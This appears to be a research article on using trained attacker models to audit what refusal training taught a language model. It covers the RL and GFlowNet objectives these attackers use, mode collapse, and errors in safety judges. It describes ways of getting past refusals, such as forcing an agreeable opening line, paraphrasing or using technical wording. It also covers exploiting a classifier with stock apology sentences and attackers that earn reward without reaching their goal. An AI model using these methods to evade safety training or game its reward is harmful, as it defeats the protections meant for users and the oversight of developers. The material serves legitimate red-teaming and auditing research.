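# Using trained attacker models to find out what refusal training taught a language model

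## What refusal training is, and what it might learn instead

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then on instructions paired with good answers to make it useful as an assistant. Neither step does much to teach it to decline requests. Refusal training is further fine-tuning that teaches it to decline harmful ones.

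The results can be oddly sensitive to phrasing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two requests about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both asked for the same technical figures, but o3 answered the one that read like an engineering specification and refused the one that opened by asking how to do it. The refusal must therefore have depended on the phrasing, or on the intent that the phrasing implied.

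Refusal training may teach a model to refuse based on a cue, which is some property of the prompt or of the answer so far that may or may not track harm. One proposed way to find the cue is to train a second language model to get past the refusals, then study the prompts it writes. If it learns to avoid a certain kind of word, refusal may have depended on words of that kind. The advantage of this method is that nobody has to guess the cue in advance. But using the prompts that work to infer what refusal training taught the model requires several assumptions, and each of them can fail.

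### How refusal training works

Developers mostly train refusal with three methods, often one after another. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees harmful requests paired with refusals. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as minimising the average of −log p(y | x), where x is the request, y is the desired answer, and p is the probability the model gives to y after x. Developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model that saw only refusals would tend to refuse everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) writes the combined loss as α times the loss on harmful requests plus (1 − α) times the loss on harmless ones.

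Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, say a refusal and a harmful answer. Its common form, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy made before this stage. Let g⁺ be the rise in the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the copy, and g⁻ the corresponding rise for the rejected answer. Training maximises log σ(βg⁺ − γg⁻), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and β and γ are weights. Training can increase this value by making the refusal more likely, the harmful answer less likely, or both.

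In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring program rewards or penalises them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a run that began by generating eight answers to each harmful prompt. The team threw out every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, since answers that score alike give the model nothing to learn from. A prompt that the model already refuses every time therefore drops out of training, whatever the reason for the refusal.

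Safety examples make up a small share of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a recipe that includes all three stages. In the supervised stage for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 90,000 of 2.27 million examples, or 4%, come from safety collections. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the replies in such collections usually follow one of a few safe patterns, however varied the requests.

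### Ten requests and two rules

Suppose that a developer trains a model on the following ten requests, invented for the purpose.

| Request | Harmful? | Contains "steal"? | Answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I steal a parked car? | yes | yes | refusal |
| How can I steal a colleague's password? | yes | yes | refusal |
| What is the easiest way to steal from a shop? | yes | yes | refusal |
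| Help me steal my flatmate's bank card. | yes | yes | refusal |
| Write a plan to steal a painting from a museum. | yes | yes | refusal |
| How do I wash a parked car? | no | no | help |
| How can I reset my own password? | no | no | help |
| What is the easiest way to return goods to a shop? | no | no | help |
| Help me choose a bank card. | no | no | help |
| Write a plan for a day at a museum. | no | no | help |

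The rules "refuse if the request seeks help with something harmful" and "refuse if the request contains the word *steal*" both fit all ten requests. If two models followed different rules but gave each candidate answer to these requests the same probability as each other, all three training methods would score them equally. More passes over the same ten requests would not push either model toward the other rule. If anything, a model should be more likely to learn the word rule, since it is easier to compute. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning.

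A model that learned the word rule would refuse "How do I steal second base in softball?", while one that learned the harm rule would answer it. The reverse is true of "How do I drive off in a parked car that belongs to someone else?" Refusing harmless requests, like the softball question, is called over-refusal. An attacker will look for harmful requests that the word rule misses, like the one about the car.

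More training data helps only if it separates harmfulness from the properties that happen to accompany it. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with three requests: to design a bomb, to design a cycle, and to give the history of bombs. Only the combination of task and object makes the first request harmful, but a model that never saw the history request could rely on the word "bomb" alone. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) build such contrasts by filling the same template with harmful and harmless items. They still had to add short harmless requests, because without them the safety data "pairs short task requests almost only with refusals", and a model could have learned to refuse requests for being short. Developers can add contrasts for the coincidences they notice, but nobody can list all the properties that thousands of harmful requests happen to share.

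Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether training picks up coincidences of this sort. They took 256 harmful queries whose answers explained what was wrong with the act, and added a stock refusal sentence only to the 51 or so answers whose query contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama-3.1-8B afterwards answered 36 of 50 harmless queries about shooting (photographs, for instance), against 44 of 50 when no answer had the stock sentence. Models trained with the sentence attached to other words answered 44 or 45. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the sentence went with any other word, so most of that drop has little to do with "money" itself. These are differences of a few requests in fifty, in a fairly small model, but they came from changing about fifty answers and no queries.

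OpenAI has since moved away from the refuse-or-comply scheme. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues set the reward to the answer's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. In a controlled comparison, the model trained this way was safer than one trained to refuse or comply on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. The reward no longer depends on a yes-or-no verdict about the request, but the model can still learn to react to a word that only happens to accompany risky requests. If every training request that calls for caution contains the same word, a model that becomes cautious whenever it sees that word still gets the full reward.

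### The target, the attacker and the judge

An audit by attack involves three models. The target is the refusal-trained model under examination. The attacker is a language model that developers or researchers train to write prompts that make the target give harmful answers. The judge is a classifier or other model that labels answers as harmful or not, and its labels provide the attacker's reward. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce an answer the judge labels harmful.

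That rate is less reliable than it sounds because it depends on how success is judged and how many attempts are made. Xue and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer contains no stock refusal phrase, but *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out that an answer that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. Model judges can also disagree. When Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge a sample of answers, agreement with their main judge on attack success was only moderate (a kappa of 0.40 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), mostly because the main judge was stricter. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 20% of requests with one jailbreak wrapper per request, and to 60% with ten to choose from.

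Worse, a judge can learn a superficial cue of its own. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the data behind WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, were labeled "harmful". This is the same problem as in the ten-request example, but in the judge's data. When they put stock refusal sentences in front of harmful answers, at least one of three such sentences flipped WildGuard's verdict to harmless for 38% of the answers, while neutral sentences did so for under 1%. An attacker trained against this judge would receive less reward, on average, for harmful answers that open with an apology than for the same answers without one. It might then drift away from prompts that produce such apologies, in which case its behavior would reflect the judge as well as the target.

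The attacker is also more likely to produce some prompts than others even before it is trained against the target. These initial probabilities are its starting distribution, and the probabilities after training are its attack distribution. The attacker often converges on one or a few kinds of prompt, which researchers call mode collapse. This is a nuisance for someone who wants many different attacks, but for an audit, the kind of prompt it converges on might be the most interesting thing about the attacker.

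### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often describe refusal as shallow, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call refusal shallow when it depends on the first words of the answer. If the answer begins without an apology, the model continues as if it had had no refusal training. Against such a target, an attacker should learn to control how the answer begins, for example by demanding a certain format or an agreeable first line. It would gain little from disguising the request itself.

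Refusal can also depend on surface wording in the prompt, as with the *steal* rule. An attacker trained against such a model would probably learn to paraphrase, using euphemisms, technical language, other languages, or anything else that changes the words but keeps the content. How the answer opens should matter less.

The remaining sense concerns the inside of the model. At every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers, and researchers can measure how far the activations extend along it, then increase or reduce that amount. A refusal direction is one that stops refusals when removed and causes them when added. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) treats it as established that a single direction mediates refusal, while *There Is More to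 Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes this. The harm representation is the internal signal that shows whether the model registers a request as harmful, and it may differ from the refusal direction. If refusal depends on one narrow signal, any prompt that weakens that signal will work as an attack. The attacker's prompts might then have nothing visible in common, and their shared property would appear only in the activations.

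A model can be shallow in one of these senses and not in another. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, worked mainly with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused all 100 harmful prompts, but only 3 when Kwon forced its answer to open with an agreeable phrase. When Kwon varied harm and alarming wording separately, refusal followed harm more than wording, and in the Qwen models no single direction accounted for the decision to refuse. An attacker that relied on synonyms would probably fail against this model, even though its refusals are fragile.

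Xue and colleagues found something close to the opposite. They trained Llama-2 on refusals that come after a short agreeable opening, a method meant to stop refusal from depending on the first words of a response. Then they removed the harmful part of each harmful training request and gave the model the harmless remainder. It refused 67% of these, up from 22% before training, even though harmless examples had four fifths of the weight in the loss. The model had learned to refuse harmless wording that appeared alongside harmful content in training.

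Over-refusal is a reason to suspect that a model relies on a cue, but it does not show that an attacker can exploit that cue. It shows that certain wording is enough to trigger a refusal, while an attacker needs wording whose removal prevents one. For example, a model might refuse any request that contains the word *steal* and also any request it recognises as theft. It would wrongly refuse a softball player who asks how to steal a base, but it would still refuse a car thief who avoids the word.

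### What the inference from attacks assumes

Researchers have published methods for most of the individual steps of an audit. They have used language models to write attacks, measured how far into an answer refusal reaches, and experimented on refusal directions. These lines of research are mostly separate, and no known study carries out the whole sequence on one target model. Treating a trained attacker's prompts as evidence about what the target learned is therefore still a proposal, and it depends on four premises.

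1. The attack distribution reflects the target and not only the attacker. An attacker fond of role-play before training may just stay fond of it, and a lopsided judge can pull it in some direction of its own. The step that tests this is the training of the attacker, provided that one records its starting distribution and trains copies against other targets and with other judges for comparison.

2. Successful prompts share a property. With an attacker that has collapsed onto one kind of prompt this is almost trivially true, and the trouble is that the prompts share too many properties (length, tone, topic, format). Reading the attacker's outputs, next to its failures and its earlier prompts, has to narrow them down.

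3. Refusal depends causally on that property. The main test is the controlled edit, a change to a prompt that alters one property and holds the others fixed. Measurements of the answer's opening and of the model's internal signals can then show where the dependence sits. Retraining the target to remove the suspected cue, and attacking it again, puts the same premise under more strain.

4. The search was wide enough to find the properties that matter. An attacker stops exploring once something works, so a second cue may sit untouched behind the one it found. On an ordinary target there is no answer key to check against. The test is to run the audit on models with known flaws, where somebody has planted the cues beforehand, and count how many of them the attacker turns up.

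## Training an attacker whose outputs carry information

People who train attacker models mostly want successful attacks, or a varied set of them for later safety training. An auditor wants prompts that depend on what the target learned, and as little as possible on the attacker's habits, the judge or luck. Good training choices therefore differ for an auditor, because a setting that raises the attack success rate can make the prompts harder to interpret.

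### The usual objective, and why attackers collapse

Most attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score r(x, y), between 0 and 1, for the attacker's prompt x and the target's answer y as the reward. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker this way for 50 rounds against a guarded financial-services system. In each round the attacker wrote 12 prompts for each of 4 goals, and the training compared each prompt's score with the scores of the other prompts for the same goal.

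Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, give the standard objective. Training should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score over the attacker's prompts and the target's answers. p(x) is the probability that the attacker now gives to prompt x, and p₀(x) is the probability it gave to x before training. KL(p ‖ p₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the attacker's current prompts. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows as the attacker favours prompts that were unlikely before training. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

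An attacker that always writes the same prompt x incurs a penalty of β times −log p₀(x). If the starting model gave that prompt a probability of one in a million, −log p₀(x) is about 13.8. With β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.28, so the attacker still benefits if the prompt raises the average score by more than that. With β = 0.2 the penalty is 2.8, which no score between 0 and 1 can offset. A large β therefore yields prompts that mostly reflect the starting model, while a small β barely penalizes mode collapse.

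*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the collapse comes from maximising expected reward, the first term of the objective, and that the divergence penalty only counteracts it. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that even a perfect solution of the objective tends to be concentrated if the penalty is weak or if good outputs all earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real language model may be unable to represent the ideal attacker's distribution, which would drop every failing prompt and keep the successful ones in their original proportions. Memorising a single successful prompt is easier, so the paper predicts that training with a small β will drift toward it. The prediction is qualitative,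 and the paper illustrates it on a toy model.

In an audit, an attacker's collapse onto one kind of prompt is good evidence that this kind works but poor evidence that other kinds fail. If role-play and technical jargon both got past the target every time, the attacker would probably settle on whichever it produced more often before training. A yes-or-no judge makes this worse because it gives all reliably successful prompts the same reward, so they differ only in how likely the attacker was to produce them at the start. Graded scores can show which prompts work better, but the ranking depends more on the judge.

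### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues tried to avoid collapse with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which trains a model to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. If only three prompts existed and their rewards were 4, 4 and 2, the attacker should write them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. An attacker trained only to maximise reward would score equally well with any mix of the first two prompts, including writing just one of them every time.

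Their reward is R(x) = s(x)^(1/a) · p₀(x)^(1/b), where s(x) is the judge's average score for the target's answers to x (a geometric average), and a and b are temperatures that set how much each factor counts. Training minimises

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only if p(x) = R(x)/Z. The frequency of a prompt would then be a measurement of its reward, which is just what an auditor would like. But the reward includes p₀(x), so some of that frequency still comes from the starting model.

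This objective is also closer to the usual one than it looks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) choose R so that the GFlowNet's ideal distribution also solves the divergence-penalised objective. The training differs, because a GFlowNet can keep learning from stored prompts that the current attacker would no longer write. Temperature still matters because the ideal distribution is the same. When Lee and colleagues varied it, their GFlowNet attacker lost either much of its diversity or much of its success.

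They also trained several kinds of attacker against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tried 1,024 prompts from each on ten other models. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Attacker | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on the ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 18% | 8% to 27% |
| REINFORCE (basic reinforcement learning) | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on Mistral-7B |
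| PPO (another reinforcement method) with a novelty bonus | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 4% to 44% |
| GFlowNet, then retraining on stored successes | 85% | 23% to 77% |

The REINFORCE attacker wrote almost identical prompts, which exploit something that Gemma-2b-it shares with only one of the ten other models. Lee and colleagues treat the prompts' failure on other models as a drawback, but an auditor might value them as unusually specific evidence about the target. However, with practically one prompt, nobody can tell which of its properties made it succeed. The attacker in the last row offers many prompts to compare, but a prompt that works on most models is better evidence about refusal training in general, or about the judge, than about Gemma-2b-it.

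That last attacker is also less useful for an audit because how often it writes a prompt no longer tracks the prompt's reward. Its second stage starts again from the untrained attacker and teaches it to imitate every stored prompt that scored above a threshold, with equal weight. The stored prompts and their scores are better evidence. Lee and colleagues rescored their stored prompts with new target models to adapt the attacker with little compute, and an auditor could do the same to compare several targets on identical prompts.

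In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) later made GFlowNet attackers more stable. They attribute part of the collapse to the estimate of Z, which is hard to get right over so many possible prompts. Instead of estimating Z, they compare prompts in pairs and train the attacker so that the ratio of two prompts' probabilities matches the ratio of their rewards, which cancels Z out. Together with filtering of noisy rewards, this raised the number of unique attacks from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92%.

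Kwon and colleagues' filter for gibberish matters more to an auditor than the count. Judges often give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and an attacker can get stuck producing it for that reward. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward by the prompt's probability under the starting model, which biases the attacker toward prompts it was already likely to write. Their filter instead sets the reward to zero if a prompt's least likely tokens fall below a probability cutoff. Among the prompts that pass, the reward no longer depends on their probability under the starting model, so differences in how often the attacker produces them should be more informative about the target and the judge.

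### Making the attacker move on

Researchers often measure an attacker's diversity as the average distance between its prompts' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning. Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet prompts could score well on this measure while clustering in one category of harm. Their examples all ask, in different words, how to find out where somebody lives. The team therefore also measured spread across harm categories. An auditor also needs to measure variety in how prompts get past refusal, because prompts on ten topics can all do so in the same way.

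*Active Attacks* stops rewarding the attacker for prompts it has already found. Yun and colleagues periodically fine-tune the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, reset the attacker to its starting weights, and let it search again. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds, and the extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the training time. To compare the method with a plain GFlowNet, they fine-tuned one copy of a target on each attacker's prompts, then tested each attacker against the copy trained on the other's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time and the GFlowNet attacker 0.07%.

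This should help find a second cue hidden by the first, but from the second round onward the attacker faces a fine-tuned copy of the model under audit. A prompt from round three might exploit a weakness in the original model or one that the fine-tuning created. To find out which, an auditor has to replay the later prompts on the original model. Prompts that also work there point to further weaknesses in its refusal training, and the rest are evidence about the fine-tuning.

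Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, get a similar effect without changing the target model. They train an investigator model to write prompts that make the target give a chosen answer. They first collect ordinary prompts and the target's answers, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. Next they sample several candidate prompts for each chosen answer and use direct preference optimisation to favour those that make the answer more probable. With this training alone, the investigator tends to settle on one kind of prompt, which in some runs asks the target to repeat a given text. So they train further investigators, penalising each for prompts that the earlier ones would be likely to write.

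The success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 42% after the first stage to 98% after preference optimisation, measured on 50 harmful requests with 25 tries each. The three later investigators reached 80% to 88%. Each investigator was narrow, with an entropy between 0.29 and 0.55 (entropy is higher when probability is spread over more prompts). The combined set had an entropy of 2.08 and succeeded on 98% of requests. For an audit, a series of narrow attackers may be easier to interpret than one broad attacker, since each round can reveal a different weakness while the target stays the same.

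Their reward is less suitable, though. For harmful requests, the investigator was rewarded for making the target likely to produce an agreeable opening line. Li and colleagues added a judge to check that the answers were harmful, but the reward still favours prompts that control how the answer begins. In the paper's examples, prompts from two of the rounds dictate the first line. An auditor could not conclude from this that the target's refusal depends on the first words of the answer, because the reward gives the attacker a reason to control those words whether or not refusal depends on them. To test for that dependence, the reward should be based on the whole answer.

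### One target or several

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads, or in a message that tries to override the developer's instructions. Only one family of training tasks concerns refusal. In these tasks, the attacker steers a conversation toward help that the target should not give. Results about how the attacker learned may not carry over fully from prompt injection to refusal.

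In preliminary experiments, training against a single defender (OpenAI's word for the target) often made the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against a population of defenders with different strengths countered this, because no single attack worked on all of them and the attacker did better by probing each for its own weakness. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker while keeping the defender fixed. These attackers worked well mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more prone to collapse.

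To see whether attacks were specific to one model, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models and replayed the attacks found on each model against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. This is some of the most direct support for the premise that attacks reflect the target, because the same attacker wrote all of them, so differences between the nine sets cannot come from different starting distributions. The differences could still come from chance or from the order in which the attacker tried things, and the test does not identify which property of each model its attacks exploited.

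An audit could borrow this design by training one attacker against the target and several comparison models. The same model before refusal training would be especially useful for comparison. An attacker can get harmful answers from that version simply by asking, so whatever it does differently against the target is more likely to be a response to refusal. However, an attacker trained against several models gets less training against the one under audit, and might miss a cue that only this model uses. Also training an attacker against the target alone would guard against that.

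### The judge's errors become the attacker's habits

WildGuard's errors on stock refusal sentences are among many judge errors that an attacker can learn to exploit. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Fourteen measured success at least partly with a list of refusal phrases.

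They then ran eight common judges on the same answers from two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of these answers by hand and found 48 real successes. The phrase list caught 41 of the 48 but wrongly counted 27 other answers, so about two in five of the successes it reported were false. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 and wrongly counted 45 others. For one of the models, 32 of the classifier's 34 false successes were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier reads the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal just for mentioning bombs.

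An attacker trained on that classifier's score could earn reward by asking for bomb instructions outright and receiving a refusal. Its prompts would then look like evidence that blunt requests get past the target. Missed successes are harder to notice. The HarmBench classifier, another popular judge, missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama-3, and 14 of those misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. An attacker trained with it would earn little reward for eliciting misinformation, and an auditor might take the absence of such prompts as a sign that the target reliably refuses them.

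False rewards probably do the most damage early in training. When a target refuses nearly everything, real successes are rare, so even a judge with a low error rate can give more false rewards than true ones. The attacker then builds on whatever earned the first rewards.

A judge can also count an attack as successful when it missed its goal. Liu and colleagues examined 274 exchanges that their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored as wins although its own explanations suggested that the attack had missed its goal. One of the researchers checked all 274 by hand and confirmed that none had achieved the goal. A second, specialised judge rejected 223 of them. The researchers picked these cases because they looked suspicious, so the count doesn't measure how common the error is. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses a related problem by scoring the prompt too. It multiplies the rest of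 the prompt's score by a measure of whether the prompt keeps to the original objective, so an attacker that drifts to an easier request gets a prompt score near zero.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that an attacker they trained at NVIDIA on one pattern-matching detector produced less complex attacks and more often earned reward without achieving the intended goal. They saw little of this when they used a language-model judge and separate scoring rules for many goals. With that setup, success on the training goals rose from 34% to 85%, while the successful attacks became slightly less diverse on average. An extra reward for diversity helped in some runs and made others collapse.

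When they tested the attacker on goals outside the training set, they used different judges from the ones that had rewarded it, and an auditor should do the same. They also found that using the target as its own judge generally produced stronger attackers than using a standard model. The target still seems a poor choice of judge for an audit, because a prompt that leads it to misjudge harm may lead it to make the same mistake when it acts as the judge.

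Rescoring with a second judge removes false successes, but it cannot recover prompts that the attacker never wrote because the first judge did not reward them. To find such prompts, the auditor has to train another attacker with the second judge. Findings that appear with both judges are less likely to be artifacts of one judge.

### Settings and records to keep

The choice of starting model matters more than success rates against the training target show. Li and colleagues trained one investigator on real user conversations, which may include jailbreaks written by people, and another on purely synthetic ones. Both reached 100% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which neither had trained against, the first succeeded on 26% of requests and the second on none. The attacker's instructions also matter. Padmakumar and colleagues suggested ways to disguise a request, and the attacker tended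 to use them. If the instructions suggested role-play, finding it in the attacks reveals little about the target. An auditor should record the starting model, its earlier training data and the full instructions, and save a large sample of the prompts it writes before attack training. The auditor should also note whether the attacker had refusal training itself, because that may make it avoid some requests. Liu and colleagues used an attacker with its refusals largely removed.

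The record should include the scale of the reward along with β, because the effect of β depends on that scale. Liu and colleagues report β = 0.02, but they divide score differences by the spread within each group of prompts plus 0.1. If the spread is 0.1, this multiplies the differences by five, and β acts like 0.004 on the raw scores. The temperatures in a GFlowNet play a similar role, so the record should include them too.

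Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's prompt, version and cutoff. On one five-point scale, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 lowered the measured success rate from 4.6% to 1.3% for the same answers. An auditor should also keep the answers and record separately whether the request was still harmful, whether the target refused, and whether the answer was harmful. An attack can fail because the target agreed to help but gave a useless answer, which is not evidence of a working refusal. If a separate filter screens requests, the auditor should label its blocks separately, or the attacker's prompts may end up reflecting the filter's behavior rather than the target's.

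The query budget should cover the total number of calls to the target in training and the number allowed per attack. GPT-Red's training setup lets the attacker test drafts on the target and revise them before it submits one. In an experiment with another attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that testing and revising worked better than the same number of independent tries. With few queries, an attacker will mostly find weaknesses close to the kinds of attack it wrote before training, so the target may still respond to a cue that the attacker missed.

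Separating the target's influence from luck requires training the attacker with several random seeds. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on prompts from a plain GFlowNet attacker. The model resisted 90% of a mix of attacks on average, but the standard deviation over three seeds was 14 points, presumably because some runs had found a much wider range of attacks than others. If five attackers with identical settings collapse onto five different kinds of prompt, none of them has found the only cue.

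Failed prompts are the easiest record to lose, because training has little use for many of them. The *Active Attacks* procedure clears the attacker's stored attempts at each reset and keeps only prompts that scored above a threshold. GPT-Red's procedure discards the attacker's earlier drafts and keeps its final submission. Liu and colleagues remove near-duplicates before each update. This is sensible for training, but if two prompts differ by a few words and only one gets past the target, the pair is already almost a controlled edit. An auditor should therefore save every attempt and its outcome before any filtering.

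## Reading the prompts the attacker settles on

An auditor with thousands of saved prompts can learn more from how much each style's share changed during training than from the share itself. If most of the prompts use role-play, the attacker may already have used it that often before training. For an attacker trained on the standard objective, the change in a style's share is exactly related to the reward.

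### From shares back to rewards

The standard objective is the attacker's average score minus β times its divergence from the starting distribution. Let r(x) be the average score of the target's answers to prompt x, and suppose that training has found the best possible distribution, p*. Adding a little probability to prompt x changes the objective by r(x) − β · log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) − β per unit added. If this were higher for one prompt than for another, the attacker could do better by writing more of the higher one and less of the lower, so p* would not be the best distribution after all. The quantity must therefore be the same for every prompt. Solving for p*, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in full, gives

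p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β · log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) = r(x) − β · log Z

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the left side equals the reward up to a constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats p₀ as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence and p* as the posterior. Counting the trained attacker's prompts therefore estimates the posterior, which depends on both the target's behavior and the prompts the attacker favored before training. Dividing by p₀ removes the attacker's earlier preferences and leaves the evidence.

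Here is an invented example. An attacker writes in three styles, and all prompts in a style succeed equally often.

| Style | Share before training | Success rate | Share after, β = 0.2 | Share after, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 60% | 10% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| Role-play | 30% | 20% | 21% | 0.1% |
| Technical wording | 10% | 60% | 53% | 99.9% |

At β = 0.2, direct requests are still more common than role-play, although role-play works twice as often. The formula corrects for this. The shares changed by factors of about 0.43, 0.71 and 5.3, and multiplying their logarithms by β gives −0.17, −0.07 and 0.33. The gaps between these values, 0.10 and 0.40, match the gaps between the success rates. At β = 0.05 the formula still holds but is hard to use, because an auditor would have to sample about 1,000 prompts to see role-play once and almost 4,000 to see one direct request.

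Suppose instead that technical wording starts at 0.1%, direct requests at 66.6% and role-play at 33.3%, with the same success rates. At β = 0.2, technical wording reaches only about 1%. Its share has grown tenfold and it is still by far the most effective style, but an auditor who reads a hundred prompts will see it about once. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same problem in training models to reason, where rare outputs tend to stay rare even when they are rewarded. At β = 0.05, the formula predicts a share of 88%, but the attacker can reach it only if it writes enough technical prompts to learn from. The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained wrote 2,400 prompts in all, and at a share of 0.1%, two or three of those would be technical.

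The formula is exact for single prompts but not always for styles. Suppose that 60% of the technical prompts always work and the rest never do. The style's success rate is still 60%, but at β = 0.2 its share would grow as if every prompt in it worked 90% of the time, because the prompts that always work gain so much share.

An auditor who has saved every attempt and its outcome can avoid this by measuring each style's success rate directly, which is simpler and more reliable. The formula is still useful for reading published results that give only frequencies. It also helps check the training, because a large mismatch between the measured rates and the recovered rewards means the attacker is far from the ideal one.

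### How real attackers depart from the formula

Real attackers are often far from the ideal distribution, partly because a language model may be unable to represent it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows how much this can matter with a toy model. The model writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward of 1 if the first symbol matches the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences succeed, and the ideal model would keep their original proportions. But the toy model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot match the first reliably unless it repeats one symbol throughout.

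At β = 0.2 the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The other six successful sequences should have had about half of the probability but got almost none. Anyone applying the formula to this model would conclude that those six get less reward than 000, when they get the same reward and are only harder for the model to produce. The prompts an attacker produces most often may likewise be the ones that are easiest to learn.

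Another reason is that many attackers train with no penalty. An ideal attacker would then end up writing only the highest-scoring prompts, but training usually stops before that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that under idealised training, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with training time. In the simplest such model, the probability of a prompt x after training for time t is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)), which is the formula for training with a penalty, with t in place of 1/β. Changes in log-probability might therefore still rank the prompts by score, though nobody knows the scale. Even the ranking is uncertain, because a real attacker learns most from the prompts it already writes often.

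Sampling from an attacker often excludes the least likely tokens, which removes rare prompts from the sample. An auditor who has the attacker's weights from before and after training can add up the log-probabilities of any given prompt's tokens under each version, which avoids sampling error for that prompt. To estimate what share of prompts use a particular style, the auditor still has to sample from both versions with the same settings.

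### What the word "invisible" shows

The best-known case of an attacker settling on one kind of prompt comes from an early paper on the method, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Perez, Huang and colleagues tested a DeepMind chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also based on Gopher, and the judge was a smaller version of Gopher that they had fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies.

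They first had the untrained attacker write half a million questions to ask someone. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%). They fine-tuned the attacker on questions from these 18,444, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for diverging from the fine-tuned version. With the weakest of three penalties, the chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time, and 78% of the test questions contained the word "invisible", typically to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

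Those two percentages are weaker evidence about the word than they seem. If 40% of all questions succeeded, the ones with "invisible" could have succeeded anywhere between 23% and 51% of the time, depending on how often the other 22% of questions did. The team also drew its fine-tuning questions from a set that already included some about invisibility, so the fine-tuned attacker may have used the word more often than the original attacker did. The 78% should therefore be compared with the fine-tuned attacker's share.

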